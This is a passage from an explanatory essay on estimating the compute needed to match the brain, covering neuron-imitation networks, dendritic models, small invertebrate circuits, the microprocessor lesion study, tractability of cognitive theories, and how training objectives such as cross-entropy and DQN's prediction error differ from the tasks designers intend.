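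He also guesses that a model would have to divide each neuron into pieces about ten microns long, giving hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces per neuron. Within a small enough piece, molecules even out so quickly that a single average can describe them, but across a whole neuron they do not. If each of 1,000 pieces needed its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, at about 1e6 FLOP/s per piece, the total for 1e11 neurons would again be about 1e20 FLOP/s. The agreement is suggestive, but both estimates depend on the assumption that the complexity inside a neuron matters to what the neuron does.

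In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues measured this complexity differently, by testing how large an artificial network had to be to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and this one had a long, heavily branched dendritic tree. The researchers fed random patterns of spikes to the model's synapses, recorded its output, and trained networks to predict that output millisecond by millisecond.

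A network with seven layers of 128 units each did this very well. It accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage. On a standard measure of how well a model distinguishes moments with a spike from moments without one, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.991. Carlsmith estimates the cost by counting multiply-and-add steps for each simulated millisecond:

- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 units ≈ 5.7 million
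- other six layers: 6 × 128 units × 35 time steps × 128 units ≈ 3.4 million

That makes roughly 10 million steps per millisecond. Each step is two FLOP, one to multiply and one to add, so imitating the cell takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons, the total is about 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times the 1e15 figure.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at many excitatory synapses that open fully only if the chemical messenger arrives when the voltage of the nearby membrane is already raised. They also stay open for a relatively long time. As a result, one input can change the effect of its neighbours. Ten spikes that reach the same stretch of dendrite almost together may have a much larger effect than ten spikes scattered over the tree, so the imitating network has to track where and when each spike arrived.

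Beniaguev and colleagues tested this by removing the NMDA component from the model cell. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could then imitate the cell. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), which includes this work, reports that a network of the same size fails when NMDA receptors are present. This is good evidence that NMDA receptors made the model cell much harder to imitate, but weaker evidence about how much computing power a brain needs.

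### Hard to imitate, or able to do more?

The estimate of 2e10 FLOP/s may be too high, because it is the compute used by one network that worked, and a smaller one might work too. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, think a smaller network is likely to exist, and released their data so that others could look for one. Carlsmith reports that earlier studies got good results with much simpler models. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variance in the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another model cell with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the total. These studies used different cells, input patterns and tests, so they do not show that a two-layer network could replace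 the seven-layer one.

Newer evidence from human cells, however, suggests that estimates based on rat neurons may be too low for people. In 2025, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared networks trained to imitate human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. With 128 units per layer, the networks predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every depth tested. The paper attributes this to human cells' larger, more complex dendrites and to their NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to changes in voltage. But we can't infer from lower accuracy at a fixed size how large a network would have to be, or whether the missing accuracy matters to anything a person does.

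Beniaguev and colleagues required their network to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Neuroscientists still disagree about when the exact timing of spikes matters and when only their average rate does. The target was also a model, and nobody is sure how faithful such models are to living neurons. By Carlsmith's very loose estimate, running the original cell model for every neuron would take about 1e24 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as running the networks that imitate it. So even for this single cell, reproducing its internal voltages takes far more compute than reproducing its output.

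A more basic objection is that a system can be hard to imitate without being able to do much. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which a supercomputer can predict but which cannot do everything the supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching one layer 5 neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, but Christiano told Open Philanthropy that he was very sceptical that it could.

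A simpler experiment lends some support to his doubts. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed model of a layer 5 cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two groups. They used the learning rule of the perceptron, one of the oldest and simplest artificial neurons. *Functional Connectome* (2022) describes the result as comparable to that of an ordinary perceptron, so the cell's extra complexity added little on this task. But the perceptron rule is simple, and a better training method might reveal abilities that this experiment missed.

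### A branching tree costs less than a network

Carlsmith illustrates a way to model dendrites that requires much less compute. In the simplest model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the cell body adds up the inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the total. If each addition takes 1 FLOP and the function takes 10, the model uses 1,010 FLOP.

Now divide the dendrites into ten sub-units with 100 inputs each. Each sub-unit adds up its own inputs and applies its own nonlinear function, which takes 110 FLOP. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final function, which takes another 20:

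10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP.

The sub-units let the neuron respond differently to inputs that arrive together on one branch, and they increase the compute by 11%. Each additional sub-unit adds 11 FLOP. Even with a separate sub-unit for every input, the total would be only 12,010 FLOP.

The sub-units need little compute because dendrites form a tree. Each branch sends its result only towards the cell body, whereas in Beniaguev's network every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. For a neuron with a similar number of inputs, that network needs about 18 million FLOP per millisecond, roughly 16,000 times as many as the sub-unit model. Beniaguev's network is general-purpose and had to be trained to capture how the inputs interact, while the sub-unit model is built on a hypothesis about the neuron's algorithm. If the hypothesis is right, most of the extra arithmetic is unnecessary.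 But Carlsmith's neuron is a toy example, and he does not show that it can match the output of a real one.

The small difference between 1,010 and 1,120 also depends on counting an addition for every input at every time step. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives only one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. A program that skips the silent inputs then needs 11 FLOP per millisecond for the simple neuron, one for the spike and ten for the nonlinear function. A neuron with 100 sub-units, all recalculated every millisecond, needs 1 + (100 × 10) + 100 + 10 = 1,111, about a hundred times as many, and its dendrites account for most of that total.

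Experts disagree by about as much. Chris Eliasmith, who built a brain simulation with about 6.5 million model neurons, argued in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019) that nonlinear dendrites might only double the computing required. He had found that his models of attention used more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and that nonlinear dendrites would greatly reduce the number, so a more complicated neuron may allow a smaller network. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019) that the increase could be anywhere from one to five orders of magnitude, though he too thought simplified models might be enough.

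Jonas also questioned whether the neuron is the right unit to count. Dendrites process signals within the cell, so one could ask how much a single NMDA receptor computes. One could also ask about a larger structure, such as the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. Larger units are better suited to regions with a specialised job. They are less useful in the prefrontal cortex, which is less specialised and where, in Jonas's view, a lot of the interesting things happen.

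### Replacing the locust's neuron with a formula

A forecaster who knows what a neuron computes may not need to simulate the neuron. Locusts, for example, jump out of the way when an object appears to be on a collision course with them. Carlsmith reports that one of the neurons involved seems to use the physics of its dendrites and cell body to carry out mathematical operations, including a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition.

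Voltages add easily, but a cell has no obvious part for multiplying. It could still multiply two signals by taking their logarithms, adding these and reversing the logarithm, because log a + log b = log(a × b). A programmer imitating this cell at the implementational level would simulate the channels and currents along its dendrites, but one who knows the formula could just multiply the two signals.

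Some assumed figures show how much computation this might save. A simulation that divides the neuron into 1,000 compartments, each requiring as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley model, needs about 1.2e9 FLOP/s. A program that takes one logarithm (10 FLOP), one multiplication and one addition every millisecond needs 12,000 FLOP/s, or 100,000 times less. Neither figure includes the computation needed to collect the neuron's inputs. Kording's two estimates for the whole brain differ by the same factor. The entire saving here comes from knowing what function the neuron's physics serves.

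A programmer could go further and replace the formula itself. The locust needs to get out of the way in time, and some other calculation might detect collisions just as well. To judge whether it did, the programmer would have to know which approaching objects should make a locust jump, how early it should jump, and how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

The locust is an unusually favourable case, because experimenters can control what it sees and observe whether it jumps. A less favourable case, though one researchers can also study closely, is a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals, which produces rhythms that control muscles. Carlsmith suggests that a program might generate the rhythms without modelling neurons. A 2004 study by Prinz and colleagues offers some support for this. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell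 circuit and found that very different settings of the neurons and synapses could produce much the same behaviour.

But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models cannot do. A programmer who thought the task was just to keep a rhythm would leave out those details, and the program would work until the animal needed to change its rhythm.

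### What a low-level count includes by mistake

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a trade-off between computing power and understanding. A molecular model needs enormous computing power but relies mostly on well-understood physics. A model built from the functions of whole brain areas could be far smaller, but someone would have to work out those functions, which are likely to be very complicated. Even a low-level model requires some understanding, since its builders must recognise which data are relevant and test whether the model behaves correctly.

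Digital computers show how far a low-level count can overestimate the compute needed. A V100 graphics chip performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, has roughly 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2e19 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith calculates is 200,000 times too high. Programmers have actually simulated the transistors of the 6502, a microprocessor that ran at about a million cycles per second. On a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, their simulation completed only a thousand 6502 cycles per second.

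Christiano told Open Philanthropy that a sound method, applied to a machine that performs FLOP, should estimate one FLOP for each FLOP the machine performs. Counting transistors fails this test. We can't run the same test on a brain because nobody knows the correct answer for a brain.

The brain's energy supply gives a rougher check. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses no more than about 1e20 of these molecules per second. Christiano would bet that the brain uses at least ten of them for the equivalent of one FLOP. He is very confident that, if Carlsmith's estimate is right, matching what the brain does takes no more than 1e20 FLOP/s. By this reasoning, a count of 2e21 includes some work that a better program could avoid, and nearly all of a count of 1e43 comes from physical events that don't contribute to the task. The argument depends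 on Christiano's judgment about how efficient biological machinery can be, so 1e20 FLOP/s is not a strict limit.

Counting neurons and synapses may be too detailed. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. The brain might use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity, which a digital computer could store as a single number. If this is common, Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 could be much too high. He put this question at the top of his list for further investigation.

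Complete data on a system's parts do not automatically reveal the higher-level description. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip, which they could observe and alter as they liked. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not recover a meaningful account of how the chip processes information. Engineers designed the chip and know exactly how it works, whereas brain researchers have much poorer data and no known design to check their findings against.

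A count at the wrong level can also be too low. If researchers replace a group of neurons with its average activity, but the brain uses differences within the group, the simpler model will fail at some tasks. The low estimate then looks sufficient only because nobody has tested the model on those tasks.

### Spare capacity and hard tasks

An accurate count of the brain's computation could still overstate how much its tasks require. Jonas told Open Philanthropy that a chunk of cortex might have a computational capacity several orders of magnitude greater than the complexity of the task it performs. Similarly, an accurate count of the operations in a desktop computer used only to add up prices would overstate what the task requires, since a pocket calculator could do it.

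There are reasons to expect the brain to have some spare capacity. Jonas describes biology as a mess whose mechanisms are unlikely to be as efficient as possible. Some people also manage surprisingly well without parts of their brains. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but there are reports of people born without one whose intelligence seems only mildly affected, although other researchers dispute the mildest cases. Carlsmith doubts that these cases justify cutting the compute estimate by 80%. The cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, and some tasks, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, may rely on it heavily.

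Christiano replies that a system that matches everything the brain can do must match it even on the tasks where it is hardest to beat. He told Open Philanthropy that if the range of tasks and inputs is broad enough, it will probably include one that uses much of the brain and on which the brain's method is within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible. He compares the brain to a computer from the 1960s. Its hardware was primitive and many of its programs were probably wasteful, but some of its algorithms, such as those for sorting, were close to the best possible. A replacement that had to do everything the old machine did could not easily do those tasks with less computation.

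His second example shows how much the inputs matter, because a program that looks very wasteful on ordinary inputs may be almost unbeatable on the hardest ones. Suppose a program has to find out whether a logical formula can ever be true. If the formula has n variables, each either true or false, a crude program may have to try all 2^n combinations. Clever methods are far faster on many formulas, but most computer scientists believe that no method can do much better than the crude one on every formula.

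Jonas and Christiano could both be right. A piece of visual cortex might have far more capacity than it needs to recognise a cup, while some other task uses much of the brain's capacity efficiently. Christiano argues from a general expectation about algorithms and does not name a task on which the brain is known to be near the limit of efficiency. The brain may also be hardest to beat on inputs that nobody would pay a machine to handle. If a forecaster leaves those inputs out of the task, a machine may need far less computing power than the brain uses, but the forecaster first has to specify which inputs the machine must handle and how well.

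## What it takes to specify a brain's task

Eric Jonas expects any estimate of the computing power sufficient to match the brain to have error bars of perhaps ten orders of magnitude. One of his reasons, according to Open Philanthropy, is that the high-level task that neural systems perform is hard to define, a problem he links to Marr's computational level. Better measurements of neurons would not remove this uncertainty.

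Jonas would also like experts to bet on questions such as when someone will simulate a neuron, but he finds these questions hard to define precisely. To settle such a bet, the two sides would have to agree on how closely the simulation must match a real neuron, and for which inputs.

Carlsmith's examples of tasks are more definite. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. Another is to get a perfect score within six hours on newly written problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Both examples specify an input, an output, a time limit and a standard, but not how often the system has to succeed, so a programmer who solves one problem in ten within an hour could meet the first description as well as one who solves nine in ten.

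A full task specification must state the inputs, the outputs, the range of conditions, the tolerance for error, the time allowed and whether learning counts as part of the task. Each choice can change how much computation a model needs, even for an ordinary task like picking up a cup.

### Picking up a cup

An engineer who wants a model to pick up a cup as well as a person does has to decide where the task begins. If the model receives the cup's shape and position as numbers, it only has to plan a movement. If it receives the signals in the optic nerve instead, it also has to find the cup among the other things on the table. If it receives a spoken request for "my tea", it has to work out which cup the speaker wants.

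When a person lifts a cup, the output of the brain's task could be a target position for the hand, a command to each muscle, or the lifted cup itself. Because lifting the cup also takes an arm, Carlsmith asks only for the computing power needed to replace the brain's role, which requires deciding where that role ends. If the spinal cord helps coordinate the muscles, a model of the brain can leave out the spinal cord's share of that work.

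The range of conditions might include only a dry, empty mug in good light, or it might extend to a wet glass, a paper cup full of hot coffee, or a cup on a moving train. If six features of the scene can each take five values, there are 15,625 combinations. A model could pass a test on a few hundred of them with a method that fails on many of the rest.

People sometimes drop cups, so the specification needs a tolerance for error. A model that is allowed to drop one cup in ten can use a much cruder grip than one allowed to drop one in 10,000. The stricter standard is also harder to check, because the model would have to pick up about 30,000 cups in a row without a drop before the engineer could be 95% confident that it drops fewer than one in 10,000.

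The time allowed for a task directly affects the FLOP/s needed to perform it. Suppose that planning the grasp takes 1e13 FLOP, a figure invented for illustration. A model with ten seconds to plan needs 1e12 FLOP/s, while one that must start moving within a tenth of a second needs 1e14 FLOP/s, a hundred times as much, for the same movement.

Finally, the engineer has to decide whether the model must learn. A fixed program might match an adult's performance for an afternoon, but it would not get better at handling an unfamiliar cup with practice or adjust to an injured finger over the following week. If the task includes these abilities, the model needs a way to change itself. Jonas thinks the complexity of learning in the brain is even more uncertain than the complexity of the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

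### Does the brain have one correct description?

The engineer can make these choices to suit the customer. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), the Stanford philosopher Rosa Cao argues that no description of the brain's computations is privileged over the others. If she is right, a neuroscientist can't discover a single right set of choices by studying the brain.

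Cao argues that any computational model reproduces certain kinds of behaviour, to within a certain margin of error, in certain circumstances. If we change any of these, a different model may be the right one. So before we can find out which biological processes matter and how precisely to model them, we have to say which relationship between inputs and outputs we care about. Cao adds that we also have to say how the system must produce its outputs. Carlsmith leaves this requirement out because he counts any method that gets the right result.

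The conclusion that no description is privileged also requires the premise that nothing about the brain itself favours one set of choices. A defender of Marr could reply that a circuit's role in the animal favours some descriptions over others. For example, the brainstem circuit that tracks the eye's position has an identifiable job, which gives us a reason to call a slow drift in its output an error. This reply works well for eye movements, but it helps less with a patch of prefrontal cortex whose role nobody can state.

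Cao also points out that engineers make the choice easy in digital computers by shielding each transistor's high or low state from other physical disturbances. The brain's functional processes have no such protection from its biochemistry. In her view, the brain uses this biochemistry to compute efficiently, which makes it harder to tell which chemical events are part of the computation.

This complicates compute estimates. Proteins in the brain interact without any extra computation, but a computer may need a great many operations to simulate their interactions. Cao thinks a model containing only the dynamics that matter for some set of cognitive tasks might not need much computing power. But without a principled way to identify those dynamics, she finds it hard to have intuitions about what such a model would be like.

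Even if Cao is right, a forecaster can still estimate the computing power needed for a particular task, such as reviewing scientific papers to an agreed standard. The forecaster chooses this task because people care about it, so it need not be the brain's one true task. Cao's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who tries to identify the computation in the brain first and then estimate how many FLOP/s it takes.

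### Three games on a microprocessor

Even if a system has a definite function, its observed behaviour may not reveal which function it is. For example, a box with ten switches and a light has 1,024 possible switch settings. If an experimenter tries 1,000 of them, the light could be on or off for each of the remaining 24, so 2^24 different functions, about 16.8 million, fit the observations.

Animal experiments leave far more untested. Jonas told Open Philanthropy that researchers can control and observe only a tiny number of bits going into and out of a rat, whose brain is very complicated. Running the same experiment on a billion rats around the clock would not help much.

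Recording what happens inside the system provides more evidence. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much this helps on a simulated 6502 chip. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording already knew the right answer, which is that the chip reads an instruction from memory, carries it out, such as by adding two stored numbers, and goes on to the next instruction.

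They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. In one experiment, they damaged the chip by forcing each transistor, one at a time, to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first image.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
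| No game fails | 1,565 |

A researcher who found the 186 transistors might conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and a particular game may happen to need one of those jobs in order to start.

Other methods gave similarly tempting results. The researchers treated each switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though they knew that the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting it. A method for finding cell types from patterns of connections divided the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those neuroscientists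 record from brains.

Some of the findings were correct. One analysis tested whether the past activity of one part of the chip helped predict the activity of another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But knowing that these signals exist doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

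The choice of behaviours could also mislead someone who wanted to replace the chip. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no way to receive a player's moves, so the researchers only watched the games start up. A recording of the images would reproduce that output with almost no arithmetic. The recording would fail as soon as someone pressed a button or loaded a fourth game, because the chip's real task is to run whatever program it receives.

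Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from processors to brains, which evolved, work in parallel and are partly random. They accept that studying what individual cells respond to may be more justified in the brain, where areas are more specialised, although careful studies have found very varied responses even within one area. In other respects the chip should have been easier to understand, since it is small, predictable and fully accessible.

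The experiment is better evidence about the methods than about what data could reveal in principle. The researchers think they would have learned more from the damage experiments if the chip had been doing the same piece of arithmetic at every step. They could also have searched for circuits that do addition if they had known such circuits existed. So a good guess about the task would have helped them understand the parts.

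A well-chosen intervention can also settle a question that recordings leave open. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits were consistent with their recordings from three kinds of lobster neuron. They found the right circuit by inactivating neurons one or two at a time, which was possible because there were so few. Even a correct wiring diagram may not show which mechanism changed a circuit's activity. In a later model with only five neurons, three entirely different mechanisms could produce almost the same change.

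### Tasks that no brain could finish

A precise specification may still be wrong because no brain could carry it out. Suppose a theory holds that people explain an event by finding the best combination of n possible causes. Each cause is either present or absent, so there are 2^n combinations. A machine that checks 1e15 combinations per second would take about a second to check them all for 50 causes, and about 40 million years for 100.

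For many such problems, including Christiano's logical formulas, a cleverer method might avoid most of this work on some inputs, but probably not on all. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) discusses how this limits theories at Marr's computational level. Brains have limited resources, so they can't compute a function on inputs so large that it would take more steps than a brain can perform. If people succeed at the task on inputs of that size, they can't be computing the function in the theory.

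To use this argument, we need a definition of "tractable", meaning computable with realistic resources. Many cognitive scientists follow the usual rule in computer science, which requires the number of steps to grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Van Rooij thinks this rule may be too strict and could exclude true theories. She prefers a version that allows much faster growth, as long as that growth depends only on a small feature of the input. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) explains that this feature, or parameter, has to be small in practice.

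Suppose a method for finding the best explanation takes 2^k × n² steps, where n is the number of possible causes and k is the number that conflict with one another. With 100 causes, of which 10 conflict, it takes about 10 million steps, which is easy for a computer. If all 100 conflict, it takes about 1e34 steps, which is infeasible. The difficulty of computing the same function therefore depends on the range of conditions it has to handle. If a specification leaves out this range, a forecaster could count a huge amount of computation that brains never do.

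Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that researchers should revise the theory of the task instead of supposing, as many cognitive scientists do, that people use shortcuts, or heuristics, to compute the original theory's function. They argue that this supposition doesn't work as an explanation. A shortcut that sometimes gives a different answer computes a different function. If people explain events by checking only the three most familiar causes, a model of what they do has to give the same answers, including the mistakes.

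Another response is that evolution gave the brain suitable shortcuts, perhaps simple rules for different situations. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) examines three proposals that rely on evolution this way and finds the same difficulty in each. Evolution would have had to find the right shortcuts, and that search may itself be intractable.

The experimental evidence is mixed but gives the thesis some support. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases where the stricter rule fails and the version with a small parameter works. In one case of social reasoning, however, the problems people found hardest were not the most complex ones according to the theory.

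Tractability can rule out some descriptions of the brain's task, but many tractable functions may fit the same behaviour. Tractability also limits only how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A function that takes n² steps is tractable by either definition, but to get a number of FLOP/s we still need to know n and the time allowed.

### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

Researchers do seem to know the task of a few small circuits. One is the crab's stomach circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes its two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm repeats about every second, and the slower one takes 5 to 15 seconds.

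In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Marder says that maintaining these rhythms can be seen as the circuit's high-level function at any given time. Neuroscientists had a wiring diagram for the fast rhythm by 1980 and a fairly good idea of how it worked. She has stayed with this small system because she knows what it does and can measure very well whether it is working.

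Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, turned this knowledge into an exact test. Their model has three units, named LP, PY and PD after the neurons they represent, and each unit produces one burst of activity per cycle. A rhythm counts as pyloric if it satisfies three conditions:

- All three units are silent just before LP starts.
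- PY starts before LP ends.
- LP ends before PY ends.

Each cycle contains six events, the start and end of each burst, which can occur in 120 different orders around a repeating cycle. Ten of these orders pass the test, because the conditions fix the order of LP's start, PY's start, LP's end and PY's end, but PD's burst can go anywhere after LP starts. In one of the ten, PD finishes before PY begins, although the real rhythm runs LP, PY, PD. Some researchers use a stricter test that only one of the 120 orders can pass. Stolting and Beer chose the looser one because the rhythm varies between individuals and species.

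A model does not have to copy any particular animal to pass such a test. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the fast circuit. Each had 34 settings for the strength of its membrane currents and synapses. All 100 produced similar rhythms, even though their settings varied widely. When the researchers changed the settings at random, some models kept their rhythm through larger changes than others. The models are therefore interchangeable only if the task is to keep a rhythm in normal conditions, and does not include keeping it when the circuit changes.

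The specification also needs the right measure of success, as the crab circuit's response to temperature shows. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature* (Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that warming the circuit from 11°C to 21°C made the rhythm about 1.75 times as fast, but each group of neurons kept its place in the cycle. The living crab would therefore fail a test that required bursts to start a fixed number of milliseconds apart, but pass one that measured their timing as fractions of a cycle.

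The researchers then blocked one of the neurons' membrane currents. With it blocked, warming made the rhythm only about 1.35 times as fast, and some bursts came earlier in the cycle. Part of this shift was already present at 11°C, but it grew with temperature. A modeller who tested only the cold circuit would underestimate how much this current matters.

Marder still sees large gaps in the understanding of this circuit. She wants to know how it keeps the timing of its phases constant when every ion channel works at its own speed, and why it has 30 neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how groups of neurons behave) when three might seem enough.

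Carlsmith asked Marder whether neuromodulators would add little to a compute estimate, since many of their effects take hundreds of milliseconds. She answered that it depends on how accurate the model has to be. A program can apply a slow change, treat the circuit as fixed for a while, and calculate only its fast activity. But the real circuit is never quite fixed, because its slow and fast processes keep affecting each other. A modeller who needs smooth changes from one rhythm to another may not be able to use this shortcut.

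The circuit can also recover its rhythm, which stops when experimenters cut off its outside inputs and returns over several days. Stolting and Beer gave their model circuits a simple repair rule, in which individual units adjust themselves according to their own average activity. The rule reliably restored the rhythm in some circuits but not in others. Whether the task includes recovery is much like the question of whether a model that picks up cups has to learn. A model of a single afternoon's rhythm could leave recovery out.

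These gaps are in a circuit whose basic job is clear. Marder doesn't object to simplifying as such, but she says that in most of the brain, researchers don't know what a circuit is doing, so they can't tell whether a simplified model has lost something fundamental.

### How much can Carlsmith leave undefined?

Carlsmith doesn't define his tasks precisely because, he says, little in his report depends on their details. This is reasonable when the estimate comes from counting the brain's parts. His main estimate counts spikes at synapses, and the number of synapses stays the same whether the person is writing code or answering Putnam problems. He wants a number large enough for any of the brain's tasks, so he doesn't have to estimate each one separately.

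The number of FLOP per spike is harder to separate from the task, because estimating it requires judging which details of a synapse matter. Carlsmith accepts that nobody knows the high-level task of most neural circuits, especially those far from the senses and muscles, and that this makes it very hard to say which models are adequate.

He could reply that we don't need to know each circuit's task. We could build a model of the whole brain, test it on reviewing papers and writing code, and add detail until it succeeded. That would be a fair test, but nobody has a whole-brain model we could test this way. For now, the evidence comes from models of single cells and small circuits, and researchers must judge them without knowing how much accuracy the whole brain needs.

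Carlsmith noticed that experts fill this gap with different starting assumptions. Some begin with a simple model that has had some success and ask for strong evidence that it needs more detail. Others assume that the brain's biological complexity matters until someone shows that a simplification captures everything important. Two experts who agree on all the measurements can therefore reach very different compute estimates. He warns that if we assume great complexity and demand proof to the contrary, the available evidence is unlikely to provide it.

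The details of the task matter much more when a forecaster scales up from one function. Carlsmith quotes Ray Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, which was based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The simulation represented the function of a region with 1e4 neurons and needed about 1e8 calculations per second, or 1e4 per neuron. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 1e15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

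This calculation depends on what the simulated region was supposed to do. Suppose the simulation reproduced the region's responses but not its learning, and that including learning would take a hundred times as much computation. The estimate for the whole brain would then rise from 1e15 to 1e17. Kurzweil's method also assumes that neurons elsewhere in the brain need about as much computation for their tasks. This is hard to check because nobody can say what most of those tasks are.

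Carlsmith gives estimates of this kind less weight, partly because he is unsure how much computing power it would take to fully replicate the functions they start from. He is also unsure what function the visual cortex performs. Designers choose the task for an artificial system, often by picking a number for training to raise or lower. Even if the system seems to do the same job as a brain region, the region may be doing something else.

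## Why cognitive tasks reduce poorly to objective functions

An objective function is the number that designers choose for training to lower or raise. Eric Jonas told Open Philanthropy that attempts to capture cognitive tasks in objective functions are "all extreme simplifications". If he is right, a network could do very well on its objective and still be unable to do the task, and the computing power it uses may be a poor guide to how much the task requires.

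### Turning a correct answer into a number

For image classifiers, designers most often choose an objective called cross-entropy. The network receives a picture and gives each of k labels a probability. For one picture, the cross-entropy is

L = −(y₁ ln p₁ + y₂ ln p₂ + … + yₖ ln pₖ),

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to label i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others. Every term except the correct label's is zero, so L is just minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Training lowers the average of L over all the training pictures.

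Suppose the labels are cow, horse and teapot, and the picture shows a cow. These are four answers a network might give:

| Cow | Horse | Teapot | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |

A network that splits its probability equally between cow and horse gets the same L as one that splits it equally between cow and teapot, although confusing a cow with a teapot is a much stranger mistake. L also doesn't measure whether the network recognizes anything else in the picture. A farmer might want to know whether the cow is limping or about to charge, but detecting this wouldn't improve the network's L.

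Someone who says that a network "recognises animals" could mean any of four things. The task is what the designers want the network to do, which is to name the animal in whatever photographs people take. The objective is the average of L on the training pictures. The benchmark score is usually the percentage of separate test pictures that the network labels correctly. The fourth is the function from pictures to labels that the trained network computes, which may or may not amount to recognising animals.

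Even the objective and the benchmark score can rank networks differently. Suppose network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 90 of 100 test pictures and 0.01 on the other ten. It gets 90% of them right, and its average L is 0.56. Network B gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every picture. It gets 100% right, but its average L is worse, at 0.67.

### Scoring points in Breakout

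In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. In one game, *Breakout*, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. One criticism of DQN is that it doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, use Marr's levels to show that this criticism could mean two things.

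At the computational level, DQN's goal is to maximize reward, which in *Breakout* means points. That goal does not include learning about objects. Designers who want a program to understand objects could make discovering them part of its objective, whether or not it uses deep learning. At the implementational level, the critic might mean that DQN's network is badly suited to representing separate objects. A different kind of network might fix this without changing the goal.

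Training in DQN lowers the network's prediction error, which isn't the game score either. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes the method. For each possible move, the network predicts the total reward still to come. After a move, the program compares the prediction for that move with the reward it has just received plus a new prediction of the rest. If the network predicted 10 points, then received 1 and now predicts 8 more, its first prediction was too high by 1 (ignoring the discount applied to later rewards). The designers hope that a network with accurate predictions will also choose good moves.

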